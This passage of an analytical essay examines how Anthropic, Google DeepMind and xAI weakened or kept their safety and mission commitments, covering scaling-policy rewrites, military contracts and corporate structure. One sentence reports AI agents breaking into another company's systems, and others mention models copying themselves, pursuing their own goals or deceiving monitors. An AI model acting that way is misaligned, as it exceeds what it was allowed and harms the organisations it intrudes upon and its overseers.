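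These protections apply to votes, so none of the five share classes limits what suppliers can demand when Anthropic needs more computing power. Microsoft did not need votes to help bring Altman back to OpenAI in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic has agreed to pay a SpaceX subsidiary about $120.5 billion, Google $114.5 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion for chips and data centres. Using several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms, but Google and SpaceX also build competing models.

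## Anthropic's pause commitment and its military restrictions

Anthropic's trust and share classes determine who can overrule whom, but the company's main safety promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which its board can rewrite. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a version that no longer committed it to pausing whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. That same week it refused to drop two restrictions on how the US military could use Claude, and it lost government business as a result.

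### How the pause commitment changed

Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels biologists use for dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the requirements of the next level.

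Staff would test for dangerous abilities every three months, and whenever a model's effective computing power grew fourfold. They would set the tests to trigger early enough that effective computing power could grow roughly another sixfold before the model became dangerous. If a test triggered and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training until it had either shown that the test was too cautious or put the safeguards in place. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, staff would lock down its weights and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

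Anthropic's pause commitment made almost no allowance for rivals' behaviour. According to a footnote, if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government, called the pause commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of a policy the company was "unilaterally adopting".

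The exception grew over time, as Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain. The table shows the main changes.

| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | What a careless rival changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards are not ready for the next level | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | As before | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
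| 3.0, February 2026 | With a "highly capable" model, if it is clearly ahead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards that it does not yet match | If such a rival is close, Anthropic has no duty to delay |
| July 2026 | As in 3.0, but it would also "strongly consider pausing" in other cases | As in 3.0 |

The broader exception of 2024 was in a footnote. The summary at the front of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the document "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so most readers would have thought the promise unconditional. That version also narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic made this change in May 2025, the month it first applied level 3 safeguards.

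Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, defines a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophe is unlikely. This requirement lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that can see its rivals behaves the same way.

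Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, which apply whatever its rivals do. It added a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. If it decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new version but came to prefer honest limits to a promise Anthropic would not have kept. They still object that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

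These additions do not replace the pause, because reporting a danger does not necessarily stop it. Anthropic renounced the promise openly instead of gradually abandoning it. It had the formal right to do so because the policy had always allowed the board to change it after consulting the Trust, but the people outside the company whom the promise was meant to protect had no say.

The timing of version 3.0 of the policy is somewhat suspicious. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), the company decided on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Under the old policy, if a model crossed this threshold, Anthropic had to show how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and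 the requirement. However, the rewrite had been under way for about a year, and Anthropic published a report on this risk for Opus 4.6 even though it did not think the old policy required one.

### The argument against pausing alone

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it at length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. OpenAI's move towards profit had irked him in 2017. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so he has a large financial interest in the company. He and Anthropic argue that pausing alone would not make the world safer, because less careful developers would take the lead.

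The danger depends on what all developers do, but one company's restraint can still reduce it. Suppose, for illustration, that three laboratories each run an independent 2% risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. If one stops and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. The pause increases the overall risk only if it raises the risk from each of the other two from 2% to more than roughly 3%.

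Nobody knows whether a pause by Anthropic alone would make AI development more dangerous. The race model implies that it would make development safer, since teams take more care when there are fewer of them, but the model assumes that all teams start out equally careful. Anthropic believes that it is more careful than the rest. If it is right, a pause might send its customers and researchers to less careful laboratories. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an earlier essay in favour of such policies, accepts that a global, enforced pause could reduce risk significantly, but calls the effects of a pause in the West alone "more ambiguous" if the production of new computing hardware continued.

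Anthropic also assumes that its rivals would not pause if it did. Karnofsky thinks some companies close to the frontier would see a pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning", though he names none. But every laboratory can say this about the others. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI first publicly acknowledges the change and judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In its own framework, Google DeepMind presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that they do much less good if other companies don't adopt them.

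Each of these clauses is reasonable by itself. But if every company waits for strong evidence that the others are careful, all of them can be careless without breaking their own rules. Askell and colleagues would say that the companies need a way to check on one another, and none of the three frameworks creates one.

Karnofsky predicts that such a policy won't lead any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own. OpenAI slowed some training in August 2026, but only after its agents had broken into another company's systems. This suggests that a company can slow down alone once the harm is visible, though it doesn't refute his prediction.

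Anthropic further argues that a company that pauses loses its ability to do safety research and to influence others. The 2023 policy addressed this by having Anthropic go on selling its existing models during a pause and use the time to finish the safeguards. The governance commitments in version 3.0 omit the promise to keep the company's finances ready for a pause. Given its spending commitments, Anthropic could probably survive a pause of some months but not of several years. Karnofsky has years in mind, because the higher safety levels would probably require protection against the best state hackers. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0, cites a report by the research organisation RAND that the strictest such standard is "currently not possible". Karnofsky's argument is therefore much stronger against the old requirements for future models than against a delay of any length.

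Karnofsky doubts that a pause would do good by alarming governments, because a company that cannot show its model is safe may also be far from showing that it is dangerous. Anthropic adopted level 3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk from biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after supporting a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects most people would see a pause in such circumstances as a false alarm.

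Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that might have led others to act. They think a report calling the risk unacceptable would not get the same reaction if Anthropic released the model anyway. A reply to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong adds that political will depends partly on what the leading developers tell the public. The critics' argument is stronger on this point. Anthropic gave an "anti-regulatory political climate" as a reason for the change, but it is one of the few companies whose warnings politicians would find hard to ignore. Karnofsky himself accepts that pausing to sound the alarm may one day be the best option.

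Karnofsky's most persuasive reason is that the commitment put pressure on Anthropic's own judgment. Under its policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced a very costly pause. He says there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. However, any rule with serious consequences creates this pressure, and one remedy is to let someone else apply the rule. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review and must approve the reviewers, which is a partial remedy.

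Critics were angriest that Anthropic had let people believe the policy was binding. One LessWrong commenter writes that employees told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company, and he adds that a commitment its maker can change at any time is not a commitment. Another says that people had made career decisions because of the policy. Karnofsky replies that the early proposals for such policies always included escape clauses, and that he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. But he concedes that the policy easily gave the impression of a binding promise and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, who had never trusted the policy and asked others to notice that he had been right to call it empty.

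The policy worked where the goal was hard but achievable, so calling it "empty" goes too far. Anthropic built filters that block questions about biological weapons, and Karnofsky credits the policy with getting many busy departments to cooperate on them.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

By early 2026 the Defense Department was using Claude on classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The department wanted permission for any lawful use, and in late February Amodei refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. That label restricts military contractors' use of a supplier, and the government had mainly applied it to firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

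The government's case is mostly that Congress, the courts and elected officials should set the limits on surveillance and the use of force, rather than a company nobody elected. Voters can remove the politicians who set those limits. A manufacturer that sells aircraft to the air force does not choose the targets, and if every supplier could add moral conditions, the military would have to follow dozens of different sets of rules. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work in an emergency, because they can't stop during a missile attack to ask a company whether its terms cover the situation. The department said that it had no intention of using Claude for illegal surveillance, so in its view the company was demanding a veto over lawful operations. On this view, a supplier that might withdraw or alter its software during an operation is a real security problem, even if it is American.

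Anthropic replied that the law has not caught up with the technology. Agencies can legally buy location records and browsing histories, and AI could cheaply combine these into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life, for millions of people at once. On weapons, it argued that present models are too unreliable to choose targets without supervision and could endanger soldiers as well as civilians. It also said that it supported nearly everything else the military wanted to do with Claude, and that the two limits had so far not interfered with any mission. A company may choose what it sells, and the department was free to buy from someone else.

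It could do so easily, since rivals were willing. Elon Musk's xAI accepted the standard of any lawful use. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It said its agreement contained the same two limits, but it accepted use for all lawful purposes and relied on existing law, its own engineers and technical controls to enforce the limits. If the law permits a kind of mass surveillance that the public would object to, OpenAI's version gives less protection than a flat ban.

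The government's argument is a strong reason to end the contract, but it gives much less support to the designation, which also punished Anthropic through its other customers. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation that the department had made under another law. Neither ruling decided the case. When Anthropic went public in November, Moran still listed the clash among the company's controversies.

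### Money from the Gulf

Anthropic had already compromised on a principle about governments when it needed capital. In July 2025 Wired published a message in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He had long argued that democracies must keep authoritarian states from getting powerful AI. He admitted that the deal would probably enrich dictators, and he predicted that people would call him a hypocrite. But the region had perhaps $100 billion or more to invest, and he thought it would be very hard to stay at the frontier without some of it. He wanted the money without giving investors control over the company.

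Here, as in the later case against pausing alone, Anthropic accepts something it considers harmful because its competitors would otherwise pull ahead. Amodei deserves credit for stating the downside plainly to his staff, although the public learned of it only because someone leaked the message. His condition is weaker than it looks, since investors without votes can still gain influence if the company comes to depend on their next payment.

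### What Anthropic would slow down for

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", with almost the same title as a staff letter from that July, "Pacing the Frontier". Moran reports that Amodei urged the whole industry to slow down and wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to make AI systems safer. He proposed outside evaluators who work inside the laboratories, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Altman promised within days that OpenAI would match this commitment, according to the news agency ANI. In this case the company that moved first did not simply lose ground to its rivals, though accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing.

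Mowshowitz reads the October stock market filing as taking the same line. He also finds that Anthropic's central business plan is to use its models to build better models, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. The CBS News article *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports the company's warning that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that "capability could outpace safety".

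On listing day Amodei went much further. Hindustan Times quotes his promise that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems, taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. He added that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure."

In the essay, the filing and version 3.0, Anthropic makes a general slowdown depend on other companies. The listing-day promise contains no such condition. Taken literally, it restores much of what the company gave up in February, since Anthropic would have to hold back a model it wasn't confident about even if a careless rival were a week behind. Amodei could answer that he meant the ordinary time needed to test each model, which is compatible with continuing to compete. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026 fits either reading, because the company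 would "strongly consider" a pause outside the listed cases but does not promise one.

The words about pressure are also only half consistent with the company's record. Anthropic had resisted the Defense Department, but nine months before the listing it had rewritten its policy because of what competitors might do. It would say that it did this for safety, not business. Outsiders would find that hard to check, since a company that keeps its lead for safety behaves much like one that keeps it for money. Anthropic also decides for itself how much confidence is enough, so nobody else could easily show that it had broken the promise. Holding back a finished model while a close competitor released one would be better evidence.

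### Why one commitment survived

The military restrictions were cheaper for Anthropic to keep than the pause commitment. Its contract with the Defense Department was worth at most $200 million, about 0.6% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The designation threatened much more, because contractors might have dropped Claude altogether, but a long pause would have threatened the whole business.

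The military limits were also easier to apply than the pause commitment. They named two uses, and Anthropic could refuse both without new research. The pause depended on thresholds that Anthropic's scientists could not measure well and on safeguards that nobody yet knew how to build. Still, "mass surveillance" has no sharp boundary, and a company can't easily see what a customer does on a classified network.

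The visibility of the military dispute probably mattered too. The department publicly demanded a yes or no by a deadline, so Anthropic could not have given in quietly. By contrast, it rewrote the pause commitment at a time it chose, before any model had triggered it, and could present the change as an improvement. Many employees and customers were also glad to see the company defy the department. Competitive pressure doesn't come from a single opponent they can rally against, and employees who own shares benefit when their company keeps up with its rivals.

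All of these differences favored the same outcome, so the two cases cannot show which mattered most. Anthropic's other decisions provide a little more evidence. It has kept its filters against biological weapons, although they annoy some customers by blocking harmless questions and no outside opponent was forcing a public choice. The company can afford the filters, and its staff know what they have to build. Anthropic set aside its reservations about Gulf money, although the principle was easy to understand, because it thought it needed the capital to keep up with competitors. How far a commitment would set the company back in the race therefore seems to matter more than publicity, and precision helps mainly when the company can do what it has promised without falling too far behind.

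## DeepMind inside Google

DeepMind's founders tried to protect their mission with a contract. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014, on conditions about how Google could use the technology. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, DeepMind no longer had to look for investors, but it also had no charitable parent, trust or special shares. Lévesque classes Google and its parent, Alphabet, as a traditional for-profit corporation, so Alphabet's directors answer to shareholders. The founders could rely only on Google's promises and on their influence as employees Google wanted to keep.

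### The terms of the 2014 sale

The public knows of two main conditions. Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of the technology, according to the 2017 Guardian article *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, which puts the price at a reported £400 million. Google also promised that DeepMind's AI would never be used for military or weapons purposes, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) by Alexander Turner, a research scientist who resigned from DeepMind over a military contract.

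The Economist's magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that, under a document called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, the board would also control any AGI that DeepMind built. If so, Google had agreed to let a panel control what might become its most valuable asset.

Neither company has published the agreements. Three years after the sale, DeepMind would not tell the Guardian who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had met. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes one meeting, held in 2015 at Musk's company SpaceX. Musk, Reid Hoffman, and Google's Larry Page and Eric Schmidt attended, and Musk left with a low opinion of the board. By the end of that year, he and Hoffman were both backing OpenAI, so Google had a fair reason not to share its plans with that group again. That does not explain why Google kept the board's membership secret or, as far as anyone outside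 knows, let the board lapse.

The conditions were also hard to enforce. A contract protects a mission only if someone independent of the party that made the promise can sue to enforce it. Google made its promise to a company it then owned, and a subsidiary's directors are unlikely to take their parent to court. The founders could perhaps have sued if they were parties in their own names, but they would have been suing their employer. DeepMind's other staff and the public had no standing. No official had a duty to protect DeepMind's mission, whereas the attorneys general of California and Delaware have a duty to protect OpenAI's.

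### The talks over autonomy

The founders evidently found these terms too weak, because they spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal revealed the talks in May 2021, after they had failed. *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (Slashdot, 2021) reports that one of the founders' ideas was a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. They reasoned that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spin-out among the other options.

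Alphabet called off the negotiations in April 2021. Hassabis told staff on a video call and said an ethics board would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Most of its members would be senior Google executives. This was much less than the founders had wanted, since the people reviewing a profitable but dangerous use would work for the company that stood to profit.

Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), gives a different impression of why the talks ended. In the passages that Turner quotes, Hassabis says he had wanted "trustless" safeguards, which would work without anyone's goodwill, but came to doubt they were possible. He thought a governance board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch", and that principles written years ahead would set the wrong limits. So he decided to earn Google's trust and be "at the table" when safety questions arose.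 He describes this change as growing up from an idealist into a realist.

According to the Journal, DeepMind asked for independence and its owner refused. Hassabis, as Mallaby quotes him, describes a change of mind. The two versions can both be true, but Turner, who had read Mallaby's account, points out that Hassabis embraced mutual trust only after Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, had turned down a spin-out with a semi-independent board. Having lost that negotiation, Hassabis had an obvious reason to decide that independence was not worth having.

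Even so, Hassabis's doubts about boards are reasonable. OpenAI's directors had full legal control when they fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but they agreed to his return within five days. The same objection also applies to relying on one person's influence inside the company. That person faces the same pressure without a vote, and the owner can remove them at any time. A board at least has to make a decision that others can later examine.

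Alphabet's refusal is easy to understand, since it had bought the company and covered its losses for seven years, and the founders were asking it to keep paying while giving up control. The founders also had less leverage than in 2014, when they could still have sold to another buyer. Hassabis may have looked for independent funding. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with the biographer, reports that he secretly built a hedge fund inside DeepMind. With large trading profits, DeepMind could have asked for independence from a stronger position, but it continued to depend on Google.

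### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google's leaders saw it as a threat to their main business. An internal presentation reported by The New York Times described a "Green Lane" for faster ethics reviews of new AI products and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its AI laboratory in California, to form Google DeepMind under Hassabis. According to TBPN Digest, Hassabis organised researchers into "strike teams", a method he knew from making video games. The teams worked on shared code towards set goals, mainly building the Gemini models that Google sells.

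The merger made Hassabis more powerful, but it also made the terms of the 2014 sale harder to apply. A ban on military uses of DeepMind's technology is fairly clear as long as DeepMind builds its own systems. But Gemini came from a combined team, so Google could argue that it wasn't the technology the founders had sold. Outsiders can't tell whether the contract covered this case, or whether the parties changed or cancelled it.

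DeepMind also began to publish less freely. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, from interviews with current and former researchers, that the company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. DeepMind was most reluctant to release findings that rivals could use or that compared Gemini unfavorably with other models. A six-month delay protects a commercial lead more than it improves safety, and withholding unfavorable comparisons protects only the company's reputation.

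That month Business Insider reported that some of DeepMind's staff in Britain had non-compete terms that barred them from joining a rival for up to a year after they left. Google kept paying them during that time and said it used such terms selectively. The terms protect trade secrets and are gentler than OpenAI's old threat to take back equity, but they also weaken the employees' strongest means of pressure, the threat to leave for a rival. OpenAI's staff could force the return of Sam Altman because Microsoft was ready to hire all of them at once. DeepMind researchers who must wait months before joining a rival cannot make that threat nearly as effectively.

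DeepMind became less open with AlphaFold, its system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It published AlphaFold 2 in the journal Nature in July 2021 together with the code, and a year later it offered free predictions for more than 200 million proteins. When it published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it withheld the code. Researchers could use the system only through a website, for non-commercial work, with a daily limit and a restricted choice of the small molecules that matter for designing drugs. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest because they could not check or build on the results. DeepMind released the code in November 2024, but gave the trained parameters only to academics who applied for them.

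DeepMind had consulted experts on biological risks before the launch, so caution may have played some part, but commercial interest better explains the particular limits it chose. In 2021, after DeepMind had given AlphaFold 2 away, Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that Hassabis also runs. AlphaFold 3 could predict how proteins bind to possible drugs, so Isomorphic stood to gain if its competitors could not use it. Still, the six-month delay was short by industry standards, and academics eventually got a working model.

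### The weapons pledge

In 2018 Google's employees won a company-wide written promise about weapons. About 4,000 had signed a petition against Project Maven, a Defense Department contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and several had resigned. Google let the contract end and published a set of AI Principles. A section headed "Applications we will not pursue" ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". That year Google also dropped its bid for a $10 billion military contract. DeepMind, its founders and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, signed a separate public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

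On 4 February 2025 Google removed the two prohibitions from its principles. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports that Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which referred to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. In an interview that Turner quotes, Hassabis said that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted. He said Google therefore had to work with governments, which would also help it work with regulated industries such as banking and health care. He denied having compromised, saying "Nothing's changed about our principles" because the main one had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

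The geopolitical argument is that if democracies need strong AI to defend themselves, a company that refuses all military work leaves it to others, who may be less careful. That is a reason to change a rule, but Hassabis used it while denying that the rule had changed. Turner replies that people commit to principles in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of them later. A promise to weigh benefits against harms doesn't serve that purpose, because it doesn't prohibit anything.

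Google's change meets the test for mission drift because it replaced a specific written limit with the company's own judgment and gave outsiders no comparable protection. Google could have narrowed the limit instead. In March 2026 Turner drafted a 25-page proposal that would have allowed missile defence, logistics and most intelligence analysis. It would have banned systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human control, and AI profiling of people who are not already under investigation. A review body would have advised the company, and management would have had to tell AI staff each year about any decisions to overrule it. Hassabis asked for two senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal, but Turner never received an evaluation.

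### The Pentagon contract and the staff

Google's military work grew quickly after it changed the principles. In December 2025 the Defense Department launched GenAI.mil, a Gemini-based platform for its personnel. In March 2026 Google supplied the department's workforce of three million with AI agents for unclassified work.

Google did withdraw from one project, a $100 million contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, in February 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Turner cites. The decision followed an internal ethics review, but Google officially attributed it to a lack of "resourcing". The company therefore still had a process that could stop a weapons project, but it avoided setting a precedent that employees could hold it to because it hid the reason.

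In late April Google signed an agreement that lets the Defense Department use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Hours earlier, more than 600 employees had called on Pichai in a public letter to refuse all classified work, and over 20 directors and vice presidents had signed it openly. The agreement says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight, which is weaker than the ban IBTimes UK describes. Google also accepted that it cannot control or veto lawful government decisions, and it must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Turner considers the limits non-binding and weaker than OpenAI's. Even if they were binding, Google would have little means of enforcing them without a veto.

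Google would also have trouble finding out about a breach. Classified systems have to be isolated from ordinary commercial networks, so Turner infers that Google cannot see how the military uses Gemini there, although management assured staff that it was offering access to commercial models on standard industry terms. Google DeepMind's safety framework discusses reading a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, and Turner doubts that the military has people trained to do this.

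The contract was almost certainly too small to tempt Google by itself. Reuters reported that such deals were worth up to $200 million each, less than a tenth of one percent of Alphabet's annual revenue. If Google acted out of financial interest, as Lévesque would expect, it must have been protecting its wider dealings with the government. In an internal memo, Turner pointed to Google's many other federal contracts and the antitrust cases against it. The Defense Department had also just punished Anthropic for refusing similar terms. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, guessed that Google changed its principles in 2025 because it feared ill treatment by the administration, though he said he had no inside information.

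Staff protests had some effect before the deal and very little after it. In February, about 250 employees petitioned Dean to stop any agreement without firm limits. In March, he and other Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times then reported that some officials hesitated to rely on Google because of the brief and the memory of Maven. Turner believes Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign, but nobody can know that. Turner also asks readers to discount his descriptions of private conversations because they cannot check them.

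The 2026 protest was also much smaller than the one in 2018. Its letter drew about 600 signatures, compared with 4,000 in 2018, although Google had roughly doubled in size. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all employees signed a staff letter. After the deal, Google said it was "proud" to support national security, according to Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign*.

Some employees resigned, though individual resignations rarely stop a company of Google's size. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) covers the departure in June of a Google director, whom Turner identifies as René Mayrhofer of Android security. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the engineer Sofia Liguori left DeepMind in October over its military contracts. The BBC spoke to several others who had recently resigned or were about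 to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

Others tried to unionise. In May British staff asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite. They wanted the 2018 pledge back, an independent ethics body and the right to refuse work on moral grounds. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* reports that the workers had voted to unionise, while Google said no such vote had taken place. They probably disagree about what counts as a vote, because Outlook Business' *DeepMind Workers Revolt Against Google’s Pentagon Partnership* mentions backing from union members, which is not the same as a formal ballot of all staff.

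On 12 November the two unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee to order such a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report by WIRED, says about 1,000 staff are eligible. A union official complained that management had treated the earlier talks as a box-ticking exercise. Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of a union. Even if the unions won, staff would have limited power over military contracts, since British law does not require an employer in this position to bargain over anything except pay, hours and holidays. A recognised union could press for more, and its members could act together, unlike the staff who resigned individually.

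### What Google's money bought

Under Google, DeepMind hardly had to think about money for years. In 2019, the year OpenAI first took investors, DeepMind lost £477 million and its parent wrote off a £1.1 billion loan. Few outside investors would have accepted such losses from a laboratory with almost no customers. DeepMind worked on the board game Go and on protein structures, which promised little income. AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and scientists everywhere could use its predictions for free. If benefiting humanity means useful science, DeepMind kept its promise better in those years than most laboratories that had to please investors.

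DeepMind kept this freedom only until Google needed its researchers for something else. It reported its first profit in 2020, but its revenue came from other Alphabet companies, so it depended on its owner for income. When ChatGPT threatened Alphabet's business, Pichai could redirect the whole laboratory without asking a charity's board, a trust or a state official. OpenAI, by contrast, needed about a year and the consent of two attorneys general to change its structure.

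Being part of Google did not protect DeepMind from competition for staff either. In June 2026 Jumper left for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, a leader of the Gemini project, left for OpenAI. *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that engineers blamed aggressive recruiting, frustration at falling behind and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public. Google had recently disbanded the AlphaFold team, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026).

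Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the daily management of DeepMind from Hassabis in August and reports directly to Pichai. Hassabis became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Pichai presented the new role as a chance for Hassabis to focus fully on the future of AGI, in an email to staff reprinted in The Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'*. Several engineers told Nolan they feared that the firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. Hassabis will still advise the laboratory, but his strategy since 2021 had depended on taking part in decisions, and he now has less direct control over them.

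Legal independence might not have saved the mission, because a separate DeepMind would still have needed Google's money and computers. OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft show how much power a supplier can have over a laboratory it does not own. But a separate company's directors could have refused to license its models for classified work, or at least would have had to vote on it. The sale was good for scientific research but bad for the promises about weapons and the control of AGI, which depended on secret terms that nobody independent of Google could enforce. In 2014, when Google still needed their signatures, the founders could have asked for published terms and an outside body with the right to sue.

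## xAI and Safe Superintelligence: missions that rest on a founder

DeepMind's founders lost control of their laboratory by selling it. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever each left OpenAI after a disagreement and started a laboratory that depends on its founder much more than DeepMind ever did. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, a researcher from OpenAI. Neither company is publicly known to have a charitable parent or a trust that could hold it to its purpose. Musk's power comes from his votes, while Sutskever's comes at least partly from investors having little reason to own SSI without him.

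### xAI's promise in Nevada

When Musk introduced xAI in July 2023, he said its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. He had incorporated it in Nevada that March as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. Its legal purpose, as quoted by The Decoder, was the more modest one of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole".

Nevada requires more disclosure than Delaware, where a PBC reports only to its stockholders and only every two years. According to The Decoder, xAI had to have an outsider assess its impact every year and publish a report. Under Public.Law's *NRS 78B.180*, directors who think the company has failed to pursue its public benefit must describe how in that report. A missing report is itself a ground for a lawsuit under the definition in FindLaw's *Nevada Revised Statutes § 78B.030*. But the section on lawsuits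 in Justia's *2022 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2022) lets only the company, or someone suing on its behalf, normally a stockholder, bring such a claim. As in Delaware, members of the public who think the company is harming them cannot sue under these provisions.

xAI had given up the status by 9 May 2024, about 14 months after it was formed. The public learned of this in August 2025, when CNBC reported it from Nevada's records. xAI had made no announcement, and in May 2025 Fortune (2025) still listed it with Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. A quick search of the state's website might not have corrected the mistake. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a page from Nevada's business portal, describes X.AI Corp. only as a "Domestic Corporation" even for the period when it was a benefit corporation. To learn more, a reader would have had to get the filings themselves.

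xAI's stockholders probably knew that the company had ended its benefit corporation status. Nevada's benefit corporation law describes a two-thirds vote open even to stockholders who normally can't vote. States with similar laws usually require such a vote to end the status, and if Nevada does too, xAI's investors must have approved the change.

The directors no longer had a duty to pursue a public benefit or to report on it, and stockholders could no longer sue them for failing to do so. The directors could still consider the public's interests, because Nevada lets any company's board consider customers, employees and the community. The change meets the test for mission drift, since xAI dropped a written commitment and put nothing comparable in its place. The lost protection was weak, though, and its most useful part for outsiders was probably the yearly report.

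### The mergers with X and SpaceX

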